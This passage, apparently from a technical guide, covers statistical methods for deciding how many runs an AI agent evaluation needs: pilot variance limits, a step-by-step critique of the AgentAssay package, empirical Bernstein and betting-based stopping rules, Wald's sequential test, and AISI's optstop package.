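|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 2.4, 38 | 5.6, 87 |
| 10 | 16 | 21 | 1.7, 26 | 2.7, 42 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.4, 22 | 1.9, 29 |

Stein's totals are smaller because that method guarantees coverage averaged over all pilots. The upper limit protects against a pilot that understates the variance, which matters more to someone who will run the evaluation only once. Clinical researchers still use such limits. The 2026 trial protocol *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff* plans its main trial to have at least 80% power even if the standard deviation is at its one-sided 90% upper limit.

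Whitehead and colleagues prefer a smaller adjustment that keeps the average power at its target. They also show that a bigger pilot can reduce the total number of patients needed. In their example, where the pilot data don't enter the final analysis, a pilot of 24 patients leads to a main trial of 760, for a total of 784, while a pilot of 46 leads to a main trial of 716, for a total of 762. Making the pilot too small generally added more patients to the total than making it too large.

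These multipliers assume normally distributed scores. They don't work after a pass/fail pilot in which every run had the same result, because the measured variance is zero and multiplying it by 2.4 still gives zero. They can also be far too small for the two-peaked agent, whose pilot variance could be 270 times too small. The exact limits are better in both cases.

A minimum number of runs prevents the worst early stops. In the earlier example of checking after every run, an evaluator who waits until the tenth run would stop there 25% of the time, and ±2 would then have 89% coverage, compared with 52% when stopping after two runs. *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (2026) uses a minimum that grows as the target width shrinks. But a minimum that suits ordinary variation may be much too low for rare failures. For example, a system that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of passing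 all of its first 20 runs.

Estimating the variance again midway lets the evaluator correct a poor first estimate. With a pilot of five runs and a planned total of 38, for example, a second estimate after 20 runs has 19 degrees of freedom instead of four, and the 80% multiplier falls from 2.4 to 1.4. Tavernier and Giraudeau caution that the second estimate may also be very imprecise, and that researchers may lack the resources for a larger total. A second estimate can't help if the first was so low that testing has already ended, so this method works best with a minimum number of runs. For comparisons, Tavernier and Giraudeau suggest planning for 90% power instead of 80%. In their simulations, this cut the share of trials with less than 60% power from 23% to 13% but required about a third more runs.

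## AgentAssay: a published method checked step by step

AgentAssay is an open-source Python package that sets the number of runs from the variance of an agent's traces. Developers use it for regression testing, to check whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model has made the agent worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), the technical report that describes the package, claims that a small pilot can cut the total for a stable agent from about 100 runs to between 15 and 25, with nearly the same error rates. But the low totals come mostly from a fixed minimum, not from the measured variance, and the report's guarantee about error rates contains several mistakes.

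### From traces to a number of runs

The evaluator starts with a pilot of five to ten runs. The package converts each trace into a list of 14 numbers, which Bhardwaj calls a *behavioural fingerprint*. Some give the share of steps that used each tool or type of action. Others describe the trace's length, branches and nested tool calls, the length and complexity of the final output, errors and recoveries, and cost.

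The total trace variance, σ²_trace, is the sum of the variances of these features across the k pilot runs. Bhardwaj classes an agent as stable if the total is below 0.05, moderate if it is between 0.05 and 0.25, and volatile if it is higher. The number of runs, rounded up, is

n = (z_α + z_β)²σ²_trace/Δ² + (d + 1)/2,

where Δ is the smallest change in behaviour that the test should detect, and d is the number of independent combinations of features needed to account for 95% of the variance.

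Bhardwaj's Algorithm 4 then raises n to k + 5 if the formula gave less, and multiplies the result by 1 + √(2/k) to allow for error in the pilot variance. The three classes don't affect the calculation, which uses the variance itself.

### The worked example, recomputed

Bhardwaj's example has a trace variance of 0.05, a target Δ of 0.5, d = 5, a one-sided 5% significance level and 90% power. The formula's first term is 1.71 and its second is 3, so it gives five runs. With a ten-run pilot, the minimum raises this to 15, and the safety factor of 1.447 then raises it to 22. Without the minimum, the safety factor would raise five runs to eight. The advertised range of 15 to 25 therefore depends on the minimum.

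With the same settings, other variances give these totals:

| Total trace variance | What this value marks | Formula alone | After Algorithm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Top of "stable" in the paper | 5 | 22 |
| 0.25 | Top of "moderate" in the paper | 12 | 22 |
| 1.5 | Top of "stable" in the software | 55 | 80 |
| 3.5 | Largest possible if all 14 features lie between 0 and 1 | 123 | 179 |
| 5.0 | Top of "moderate" in the software | 175 | 254 |

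Every agent the paper classes as stable or moderate gets 22 runs. The number of runs rises only when the variance passes 0.35, well into the volatile class. For most of the range the method was designed for, an evaluator could skip the variance calculation and make 22 runs.

With a five-run pilot, Algorithm 4 gives a total of at least 17 runs. The example on Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* download page also has a total of 17, and advertises a saving of 83% over 100 runs. But the example uses a ten-run pilot, for which the algorithm's minimum is 22 runs.

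A footnote in the paper gives different thresholds for the software, 1.5 and 5.0. With these, the measured variance does affect the total number of runs, but the promised saving shrinks. Agents that count as stable could need anywhere from 22 to 80 runs, and only those with a variance below about 0.41 would stay within 25. When the variance is above about 1.9, the method takes more than the 100 runs it was meant to improve on, although Bhardwaj states that this never happens.

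The software's upper threshold also conflicts with the proof, which assumes that every feature lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, a ten-run pilot can't produce a total variance above 3.9, so no agent could reach the 5.0 needed to count as volatile. The fingerprint's definition also violates the proof's assumption, because it includes the raw length of the output in tokens. A standard deviation of one token in that length would add 1 to the total variance, four times the paper's threshold for volatile. The features need a common scale before any of these thresholds can mean much.

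### Counting stability twice

AgentAssay calls Δ a *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far apart two averages are in units of run-to-run variation, with an allowance for features that vary together. For a single feature with standard deviation σ whose average shifts by δ, the distance is δ/σ. A shift of 0.1 is therefore a distance of 1 if σ is 0.1, and a distance of 2 if σ is 0.05.

Because this distance already accounts for variance, the formula should not multiply by variance again. The usual formula for comparing two versions is proportional to σ²/δ², or 1/Δ². Bhardwaj's formula is proportional to σ²/Δ², which equals σ⁴/δ². Halving the standard deviation should cut the number of runs to a quarter, but in this formula it cuts the first term to a sixteenth.

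The paper contains another formula for the same problem that doesn't make this mistake. Bhardwaj compares two sets of fingerprints with Hotelling's T² test, an extension of the t-test to several features at once, and gives its sample size as

n = (d + 1)(z_α + z_β)²/Δ² + (d + 1)/2.

With Δ = 0.5 and d = 5, this gives 209 runs, compared with five from the adaptive formula. A standard power calculation for Hotelling's test gives about 135 runs of each version. With 22 runs of each, the test would detect a change of this size about 18% of the time, not 90%.

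The adaptive formula makes more sense if Δ is a distance in the original units of the features. Then σ²/Δ² has the right form, apart from a factor of 2 for sampling both versions, and 22 runs of each are more than enough in Bhardwaj's example. But the change to be detected is then very large, because with a total variance of 0.05, a shift of 0.5 is at least 2.2 standard deviations. An agent would have to move about 35% of its steps from one tool to another to shift its fingerprint that far through tool use alone.

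### A fingerprint without a score

Neither reading of Δ gives the number of runs needed to detect a fall in the pass rate. Bhardwaj's proof treats the pass rate as one component of the fingerprint, but the paper's definition of the fingerprint doesn't include it. The closest feature records whether any step produced an error, and an agent can fail a task without one. A guide to the software, Bhardwaj's *Token-Efficient Testing* (2026), does include success or failure in the fingerprint. Even then, it would be only one feature of many, and its variance would have little influence on the total.

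An agent whose traces barely vary may still pass only half its runs. Algorithm 4 would assign it 22 runs, which would measure its pass rate only to within about 21 percentage points.

A regression test has the same difficulty. Suppose a change lowers an agent's pass rate from 90% to 80%. The paper's formula for comparing pass rates requires 215 runs of each version for 90% power. With 22 runs of each, power is about 24%. This gap doesn't depend on how much the traces vary.

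Bhardwaj also argues that a test on fingerprints is strictly more powerful than a test on pass rates, because a fingerprint contains more information. This is true for changes that affect the trace but not the score, such as a switch to a slower tool that still gives correct answers. But extra features also add noise. If a change affects only one of five independent features, a five-feature test needs about 1.6 times as many runs as an ordinary two-sided test of that feature.

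### What ten pilot runs can guarantee

Bhardwaj claims that with at least ten pilot runs, the estimated variance is within 30% of the true variance at least 95% of the time. The proof assumes that the estimate follows the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of pilot runs. Under that assumption, the probability with ten runs is only about 48%. Reaching 95% would take about 87 pilot runs.

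The paper's 95% range for the true variance is also wrong. For ten runs, it should be 0.47 to 3.33 times the estimate (9/19.02 to 9/2.70), but Bhardwaj gives 0.51 to 2.30. The upper end matters more because it limits how badly the evaluator might undersize the test. The true variance is more than 2.30 times the estimate in about 8% of pilots, compared with the 2.5% that the paper's range implies.

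According to the next step of the proof, if the true variance is 2.3 times the estimate, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed changes each rise by at most half, so the evaluator would miss up to 15% of changes instead of 10%. But in a one-feature test where Δ is in the original units, the evaluator would miss about 39%. The false-alarm rate would hardly change, because the final test uses the variance of the new results.

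The chi-squared calculation can understate the precision of the estimate because it treats the total trace variance as the variance of a single quantity. When the total is a sum over several features, their errors partly cancel. With five independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, ten runs would put the estimated total within 30% of its true value about 85% of the time, rising to 93% with eight such features. If one feature supplies most of the variance, as output length easily could on an unscaled fingerprint, the chance falls back towards 48%.

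For a pilot of ten runs, the safety factor adds 45% to the number of runs, which is enough in only about 72% of pilots if the variance comes from a single normally distributed feature. The 80% and 95% upper confidence limits on the variance used in clinical research would multiply the number by 1.7 and 2.7. In Bhardwaj's example, the minimum of 15 runs protects far more than the safety factor, because it triples the formula's result before the factor is applied.

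### The baseline of 100 runs

Bhardwaj measures the claimed four- to sevenfold saving against 100 runs, described as a total based on the worst-case variance. That total is meant to detect a 10-point fall at 5% significance and 90% power. The paper's first sample-size formula gives 100 runs for this only when the pass rate is about 95%. At the worst-case variance of 1/4, it gives 526. The one-sided formula for comparing two versions gives about 428 runs of each.

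Testing whether an agent has fallen from a fixed standard of 90% to 80% is a different question. At the same error rates, it takes about 102 runs of the new version and none of the old. Many release checks have this form, and a total of about 100 runs is a fair baseline for them.

The low baseline makes the advertised saving look smaller than it would against a true worst case. Replacing 428 runs with 22 would be a reduction by a factor of more than 19. But the two tests don't give the same assurance about the pass rate, so neither figure measures a real saving.

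### The experiment

Bhardwaj reports 7,605 runs, which cost $227 and covered five models and three types of work: online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the first phase, Bhardwaj ran each of seven configurations of the package 50 times for every combination of model and type of work, a total of 5,250 runs. The average run used between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, so these were short tasks. Bhardwaj notes that the evaluation didn't include agents that take hundreds of steps.

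The second phase compared five ways of setting the number of runs, using four of the models:

| Method | Mean runs | Cost saving | Reported "power" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 100 | none | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 79.5% | 86% |
| The same, with a variance-based budget | 20.3 | 79.7% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 100% | 94% |

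Almost all the saving in live runs came from the sequential probability ratio test. Setting the budget from measured variance left the mean at 20.3 runs and reduced cost by a further 0.2 percentage points. That mean is below the 22 runs that Algorithm 4 gives for the ten-run pilot, which suggests that the sequential rule usually ended the test before it reached the budget.

Every agent passed every run in this phase, so the sequential test received the same results each time and always stopped after 22 runs. Identical results would produce identical run counts for any type of work, which explains why the saving was the same across the three types tested, a pattern Bhardwaj describes as remarkably stable. The experiment provides little evidence about agents that sometimes fail, for which the number of runs is hardest to set. At 95% confidence, 22 passes in a row rule out only failure rates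 above 12.7%.

The figures for power are harder to interpret, because Bhardwaj did not deliberately make any agent worse. He says that experiments with such changes are in preparation. If the fingerprint test compared two batches of runs from the same unchanged agent, its 86% detection rate would be a false-alarm rate, against a target of 5%. The test may have picked up real differences in behaviour, but the experiment offers no way to tell these from false alarms. The figures also vary within the paper, which gives 79%, 80% and 86% for the fingerprint methods and both 94% and 98% for the full system.

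The run counts are also inconsistent. The second phase had 25 repetitions for each of ten pairings of a model with a type of work, so the fixed method alone would need 25,000 fresh runs. Only 2,355 of the 7,605 runs were left after the first phase. Either the repetitions reused many runs, in which case they weren't independent, or the total of 7,605 counts something other than individual runs.

The 100% saving can't apply to a new version of an agent. Stored traces cost nothing to reanalyse, but they show how an earlier version behaved. Under Bhardwaj's own theorem on stored traces, detecting a regression requires fresh runs of the new version.

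### Parts worth keeping

Stored runs of the old version can still greatly reduce the number of new runs needed. In the worst case described above, testing two versions takes about 428 runs of each. An evaluator who already has 428 suitable runs of the old version needs only 428 new ones, all of the new version. With a very large stock of old runs, that number falls towards 214, because the old version's average then has almost no sampling error. The old runs must come from the same tasks, settings and serving conditions as the new ones.

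Evaluators can also search stored traces for rule violations without running the agent again. If an agent was forbidden to issue refunds and a trace records one, the agent broke the rule, however few traces there are. If evaluators find no violations, they can only put the usual upper bound on the violation rate.

AgentAssay reports a pass only if the whole confidence interval lies at or above the required pass rate, and a failure only if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the verdict is *inconclusive*. With a required rate of 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, and one that passes 180 of 200 gets a pass. An evaluator who stops after too few runs will therefore usually get an inconclusive verdict instead of a false pass.

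Fingerprints may also help find changes that a pass rate misses, once an evaluator has measured the false-alarm rate. To measure it, the evaluator can split runs of one unchanged agent into two random batches, apply the test, and repeat with many fresh sets of runs. A test with a 5% significance level should flag about 5% of the pairs of batches. The evaluator can then change the agent in known ways, such as removing a tool or shortening the prompt, and count how often the test detects the change.

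Bhardwaj advises varying the seed and the temperature between repeated runs so that a provider's cache doesn't return the same reply. But the temperature can affect the pass rate, so the evaluator should vary only the seed and turn the cache off.

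## Stopping while watching the results

In Bhardwaj's experiment, a sequential test saved far more runs than the variance estimate did, because the evaluator could end each test as soon as the results were clear. Such rules stop early on steady systems and continue on erratic ones, and they don't depend on a single pilot. But they require intervals or tests designed for repeated checking.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

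Suppose an agent passes 95% of its runs. Starting with the 20th run, an evaluator calculates the ordinary interval after each run and stops once the half-width is 5 points or less. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 runs all pass. The measured variance is then zero, so the evaluator stops and reports a pass rate of 100% ± 0. If the first 20 runs include a failure, the evaluator continues and usually gets a reasonable estimate. The intervals contain the true pass rate at most 64% of the time, because sampling tends to end when the measured variance is low by chance.

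Comparisons between versions have a related problem, because each additional check makes a significant difference more likely to appear by chance. If two versions are identical and an evaluator applies a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate is about 19%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is eventually certain.

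*Efficient Stopping Rules* (Mnih, 2008) measured how often a published rule of this type fails. The rule, by Holmes and colleagues, aims to estimate a mean to within 10% of its true value with 90% confidence. It starts with a minimum number of scores, uses the normal approximation to calculate how many are needed, and checks again once it has that many. Mnih simulated scores with a true mean of 0.1 from a normal distribution and from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values. The estimates should have missed the target no more than 10% of the time.

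| Minimum number of scores | Failures, normal scores | Failures, Laplace scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.1% | 35.5% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 22.2% |
| 500 | 10.3% | 13.1% |

The normal scores had a standard deviation of 1, so the rule should have required about 32,700 scores. If the first 30 average 0.3, the formula gives only about 3,600. A direct calculation gives almost exactly 25.1% for an evaluator who sets the total from the first 30 scores and never checks again. The table therefore probably measures the harm from misleading early scores, which a second check would often have caught. It is still good evidence against the common advice that 30 observations are enough for the normal approximation.

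### A bound that uses the measured variance

A safe stopping rule needs an interval that stays wide enough even when the measured variance is too low. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a suitable bound for independent scores between 0 and 1. If s² is the variance measured from n runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean − measured mean ≤ √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

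Statisticians call this an *empirical Bernstein bound*. The square-root term, called the variance term, is proportional to the measured standard deviation. The other term, called the range term, depends on the length of the scoring scale (1 here), not on the measured variance. It shrinks faster than the variance term as runs accumulate, but it stays above zero even if every score is the same.

Six-sevenths of the range term protects against underestimating the variance. Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, which gives a similar bound using the true standard deviation, σ. They then prove that σ is at most s + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at least 1 − δ, the same limit that Yamin uses for partial-credit pilots. Each of these two bounds gets half the allowed error probability, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). Replacing σ with its upper limit adds at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1),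 and Bennett's inequality contributes ln(2/δ)/(3n). Together they give the factor of 7/3 in the range term.

For a one-sided margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, the bound gives these totals:

| Measured variance | Matching pass rate | Runs by empirical Bernstein | Runs by Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 174 | 600 |
| 0.0475 | 95% | 414 | 600 |
| 0.09 | 90% | 558 | 600 |
| 0.16 | 80% | 779 | 600 |
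| 0.25 | 50% | 1,055 | 600 |

On pass/fail scores, the empirical Bernstein bound therefore beats Hoeffding's inequality only when the pass rate is above about 88% or below about 12%. Even in those ranges, binomial methods are a better choice, because an exact binomial limit rules out a failure rate of 5% after 59 clean runs, a third of the 174 that the empirical Bernstein bound needs.

The bound is more useful for graded scores when the margin is tight. If the standard deviation is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, estimating the mean to within a one-sided margin of 0.01 takes 1,363 runs by this bound and 14,979 by Hoeffding's inequality. Both figures assume the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance.

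### EBStop and EBGStop

*Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, 2008) adapts the bound for repeated checking by dividing the allowed error among the checks. If the total allowed error is 5%, the check after run t can get a share of 5%/(t(t + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first run, 0.83% for the second and less for each later run. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the evaluation lasts. So with at least 95% probability, every interval contains the true mean, including the one at which the evaluator stops.

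Their first algorithm, EBStop, estimates a mean to within a fraction r of its true value. For scores that can't be negative, it works as follows:

1. Make a run, then calculate an interval from all the scores so far, using that check's share of the error.
2. Record the highest lower limit seen so far, L, and the lowest upper limit, U.
3. Stop when (1 + r)L is at least (1 − r)U.
4. Report the average of (1 + r)L and (1 − r)U.

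If all the intervals are correct, the true mean lies between L and U. The reported value is at most (1 + r)L, so it is at most 1 + r times the true mean. It is also at least (1 − r)U, so it is at least 1 − r times the true mean.

Checking the results after every run splits the allowed error probability among many checks, leaving each with a tiny share. EBGStop splits it among blocks of runs instead, with each block ending at a number of runs about 10% higher than the last. A single probability statement covers all the checks in a block, so the evaluator can still stop after any run. By run 1,000 there are only 73 blocks.

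The share enters the bound through a logarithm, and the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to that logarithm. At run 1,000, with 5% total error, the logarithm is 17.9 for EBStop with the shares above. The equivalent figure for EBGStop, with the preferred settings from its paper, is 12.3, including a 10% increase for covering a whole block. It would be 4.1 for a single check planned in advance, so even with EBGStop, being able to stop at any run roughly triples the number of runs needed.

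Mnih and colleagues tested the algorithms on averages of uniform random numbers, so they could change the variance without changing the mean. A rule based on Hoeffding's inequality took about the same number of scores at every variance, while EBGStop took fewer as the variance fell. In a version of this test in Mnih's thesis, reducing the variance to a tenth cut the number of scores by nearly a factor of ten. Reducing the variance from a fiftieth of its original value to a thousandth made little difference, because the range term was by then larger than the variance term.

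The advantage was smaller on pass/fail scores. EBGStop stopped sooner than a Hoeffding-based rule that also checked in growing blocks when the success rate was 99%, but later when it was 50% or 90%.

All the rules were very cautious. Mnih ran each one 100 times on each of 17 distributions with an allowed error rate of 10%, so about 170 of each rule's 1,700 estimates could have missed the target, but none did. This is reassuring about validity, though it also means the rules used more scores than the stated guarantee required.

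Evaluators more often want a fixed half-width than a relative one, and Mnih's thesis describes a version that stops once the half-width is small enough. With EBGStop's preferred settings, a target of ±5 points at 95% confidence takes about 740 runs even if every score is identical. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 runs, with no need to check the results along the way. The adaptive rule is worthwhile only for tighter targets, such as ±1 point, where identical scores would let the evaluator stop after about 3,800 runs instead of the 18,445 that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

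Mnih also proposes combining the adaptive rule with Hoeffding's inequality. Each gets half of the allowed error probability, and the evaluation stops when either reaches the target precision. In simulations, the combination did almost as well as the better of the two. It also limits the extra runs needed for high-variance systems, since reaching ±5 points never takes more than 877 runs.

### Betting against each possible average

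A series of intervals that all contain the true mean at once, with a stated probability, is a *confidence sequence*. The intervals in EBStop form one, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct much narrower ones. Their method tests every possible mean by betting imaginary money against it. For scores between 0 and 1 and a candidate mean m, the evaluator:

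1. starts with one unit of money;
2. chooses a stake, λ, before each run, using only the earlier scores;
3. multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − m) when the new score, X, arrives;
4. rules out m if the money ever reaches 20, for 95% confidence.

A positive stake is a bet that the true mean is above m, and a negative stake is a bet that it is below. If m is the true mean, X − m averages zero, so no way of choosing the stakes makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), money that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator places such bets against all candidate means in parallel, and the interval consists of the means for which the money has never reached 20.

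With a candidate pass rate of 80% and a constant stake of 1, each pass multiplies the money by 1.2 and each failure by 0.2. Seventeen straight passes turn one unit into 22, which rules out 80%. Recovering from a single failure would take nearly nine passes.

The largest possible stake against 80% is 1.25. A pass then multiplies the money by 1.25, and 14 straight passes are enough to rule out 80%, as many as an exact binomial limit requires. But a single failure loses all the money, and the evaluator could never do so after that. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore cap the stake at half or three-quarters of the maximum.

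Below that cap, stakes are larger when the measured variance is low, because steady scores make a bet more reliable. An early variance estimate is much safer to use here than in a sample-size formula. If the first few runs understate the variance, the evaluator stakes too much and gets a wider interval, but the coverage guarantee still holds. The guarantee requires only that each bet be fair when m is the true mean, and a bet is fair if its stake is chosen before the next score is seen.

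To get both a lower and an upper limit, the evaluator bets half the money on a higher mean and half on a lower one. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the resulting intervals were about as wide as those from older methods when scores were 0 or 1 with equal probability. They were much narrower when scores had low variance and clustered towards one end of the scale.

The method requires the expected score of the next run to be the same whatever came before, but scores don't have to be independent or identically distributed. An evaluator who starts with the easy tasks violates this condition, since early scores will be too high. Parallel runs can also violate it if failed runs take longer than successful ones and the evaluator counts results as they finish, because the first results will contain too many passes. The evaluator should therefore shuffle the tasks and count runs in the order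 in which they started.

### Wald's test for a threshold

An evaluator who only needs to decide whether an agent is good enough can use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test compares two pass rates, one unacceptable and one good, such as 85% and 95%. The evaluator also chooses how much error to tolerate, for example a 5% chance of accepting an agent whose true pass rate is 85% and a 10% chance of rejecting one whose true pass rate is 95%.

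After each run, the evaluator updates the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the results are if the pass rate is 95% than if it is 85%. A pass multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.118. A failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one-third. Wald's limits come from the two error rates:

- Accept the agent when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18.
- Reject the agent when the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105.
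- Otherwise, make another run.

Twenty-six straight passes raise the ratio to just above 18, which is enough to stop testing and accept the agent. Each failure adds about ten to the number of passes required, so an agent with one failure needs 37 runs in total and an agent with two needs 48. An agent that fails its first three runs is rejected.

A fixed plan with the same error rates takes 76 runs. Wald's approximation for the sequential test gives an average of 47 runs if the true pass rate is 95% and 28 if it is 85%. The true averages are somewhat higher, because a failure usually takes the ratio well past the lower limit. The test has no maximum length, so evaluators need to set one and decide beforehand what to conclude if they reach it.

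Acceptance doesn't show that the pass rate is 95%. An agent with a pass rate of 91%, between the two values, will be accepted slightly less than half the time. If accepting such an agent would be a serious mistake, the evaluator should move the unacceptable rate closer to 95% and expect a longer test.

Wald's test is closely related to betting, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out. The likelihood ratio in this example equals the money held by a bettor who starts with one unit and bets against a pass rate of 85% with a constant stake of 0.784. By Ville's inequality, an agent with a pass rate of 85% has at most a 1-in-18 (5.6%) chance of ever reaching the upper limit. Raising that limit to 20 lowers the maximum chance to the intended 5%, and an agent that passes every run needs only one more run to reach it.

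### Language-model evaluations in 2026

Researchers have begun to use betting methods to decide how many benchmark answers to grade. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a system for large pools of questions whose answers are expensive to grade, for example because they require human judgment. The system first predicts the score on each question with help from a smaller model. It then selects questions at random, favouring those where the prediction seems most likely to be wrong, and obtains their true scores. It corrects for the unequal chances of selection, feeds the results into a betting-based confidence sequence, and stops when the interval is 5 points wide, or about ±2.5 points.

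The tests covered six pairings of a small model with a larger one under evaluation. The median numbers of graded questions were:

| Dataset | Questions in pool | Standard betting method | *CELEUS* without predictions | *CELEUS* | Saving over standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
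| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

These savings apply only to grading. The model under evaluation has to answer every question in the pool before selection begins, because the system uses those answers to choose what to grade. This design would save little for agents, where the runs are usually the main expense.

The standard betting method is also a weak baseline. By Hoeffding's inequality, grading 2,952 randomly chosen questions is enough for an interval 5 points wide at 95% confidence, whatever the model's accuracy. That is fewer than the *CELEUS* median on each of the three datasets. An evaluator who needs only this precision would do better to fix the sample size in advance.

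The interval is wider partly because it includes an allowance for the difference between the pool and the wider population of questions, which arises from between-task variance. *CELEUS* assigns half of its allowed error to this allowance, whose size depends on the number of tasks in the pool, not on how many answers the evaluator grades. For a pool of 500 tasks, typical of an agent benchmark, the allowance alone would make the interval 13 points wide.

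The coverage results are more persuasive. In simulations where the evaluator stopped at the target width, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier adaptive method, missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although the intended maximum was 5%. Intervals from *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time. Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval, and its guarantee doesn't account for this reuse.

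Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study a smaller problem that is closer to agent testing. They estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark of 500 questions without asking all of them. The evaluator uses earlier models' answers to predict the new model's chance of success on each question, then uses these predictions to choose the next question and place bets. The evaluator stops when the interval for the model's accuracy narrows to a chosen total width, between 5 and 15 points in their simulations.

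Choosing questions uniformly at random often did as well as the more elaborate strategies, and sometimes better. A strategy that concentrates on certain questions rarely selects the others, so when it does, their results must be weighted heavily to keep the estimate unbiased. The evaluator must then keep all bets small to avoid losing everything on one surprising answer, which makes the interval narrow slowly. Predictions from earlier models also helped less when different questions were difficult for the new model.

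Hsu and Shekhar's evidence is preliminary. Their simulations used synthetic models. Their implementation checks only a grid of candidate means, and they say this shortcut does not guarantee coverage in general. They repeated the tests with realistic predictions only 16 times per setting. Even if all 16 intervals contained the true value, the miss rate could be as high as 17%.

### The price of stopping at any time

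A clean record shows how much the choice of method matters. If a system passes every run, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval reaches 95% after this many runs:

| Method | Clean runs needed | When the evaluator may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial interval | 72 | At a total fixed in advance |
| Betting, stake capped at three-quarters | 96 | After any run |
| Exact binomial interval, five planned checks | 104 | At a planned check |
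| Betting, stake capped at half | 143 | After any run |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 206 | At a total fixed in advance |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 738 | At a total fixed in advance |
| Mnih's rule for a fixed half-width | About 740 | After any run |

With the bolder betting cap, being able to stop at any time requires 24 more runs than the exact interval with a fixed total, an increase of a third. That is a modest increase for an evaluator who doesn't know whether failures will appear.

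Stopping while watching the results requires more extra runs when the results are mixed. Suppose the mean has approximately normal errors and the evaluator knows the variance. A standard 95% confidence sequence, built by the statistician Herbert Robbins's method of mixtures, extends 3.03 standard errors either side of the estimate at the number of runs where it is tightest relative to the standard error. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96, so even there the confidence sequence needs about 2.4 times as many runs for the same half-width.

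Checking only a few times requires fewer runs than checking often. With five planned checks, the evaluator can allow each one an error of 1%, which raises the multiplier to 2.58 and the number of runs by 73%. Jennison's group sequential designs divide the error among the checks more efficiently, so they need fewer additional runs. A few planned checks also suit agent evaluations that run in large parallel batches, because the results arrive in batches.

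Watching the results therefore saves runs only when the variance is well below the value used in the fixed plan. The worst-case fixed plan takes 385 runs for ±5 points. A confidence sequence checked after every run breaks even with that total at a pass rate of roughly 88% or 12%. With five planned checks, the break-even points are about 82% and 18%. If the pass rate is between a method's two break-even points, the evaluator would usually finish sooner by making all 385 runs and calculating one interval at the end.

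## optstop: stopping each task and each benchmark when the estimate is precise

AISI's open-source Python package optstop monitors each task and each benchmark separately and stops sampling where the estimate is already precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the package and reports that it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs in nine test settings. The package's intervals are Bayesian, so their guarantee differs from that of confidence sequences.

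### Credible intervals and partial pooling

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each pass rate is before testing. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the results to give a *posterior* distribution. A 97% *credible interval*, the default in optstop, is a range that contains 97% of the posterior probability.

The prior keeps a few identical results from producing an interval of zero width. By optstop's formula for repeated runs of one task, five straight passes give an interval from about 61% to 100%, and ten give one from about 75% to 100%. An evaluator who wants an interval 10 points wide needs at least 28 straight passes, and that interval would still include a pass rate of 95%.

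optstop applies *partial pooling* to a group of tasks, usually those run with one model on one benchmark. It estimates each task's pass rate from that task's own runs and from the group as a whole. If the group average is 60%, a task with a single, successful run gets an estimate well below 100%, while the estimate for a task with many runs stays close to its observed pass rate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the same approach for analysing finished evaluations. Partial pooling suits early stopping because some tasks end up with many more runs than others.

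The pass/fail model assumes that the tasks' log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a normal distribution, and it estimates the centre and spread from the data. The default prior for the centre puts 95% of the probability between pass rates of 5% and 95%. The group's score is the average of the estimated task pass rates.

### The stopping rules

Under the width rule, optstop stops sampling when the credible interval is narrower than a threshold, δ. A δ of 0.05 means a precision of about ±2.5 percentage points. The evaluator sets one threshold for repeated runs of a task and another for the group of tasks. When a task reaches its threshold, optstop skips its remaining repeats. When the group reaches its threshold, optstop skips everything left in the group, including tasks it has not yet tried.

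The threshold for single tasks usually has to be much looser. Reaching a width of 0.05 on one pass/fail task takes about 58 straight passes, so a task limited to ten repeats could never stop early at that threshold. A threshold of 0.4 would let it stop after five straight passes.

A simpler rule is to skip a task's remaining repeats once several have given the same result. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the Inspect evaluation software that optstop plugs into, lists this among the common uses of early stopping. Averaging the raw scores after stopping this way can give a biased estimate, as in the earlier example, where the average score was 88% but the true pass rate was 80%. Partial pooling reduces this bias by pulling the estimate for a task with a short perfect record towards the group average.

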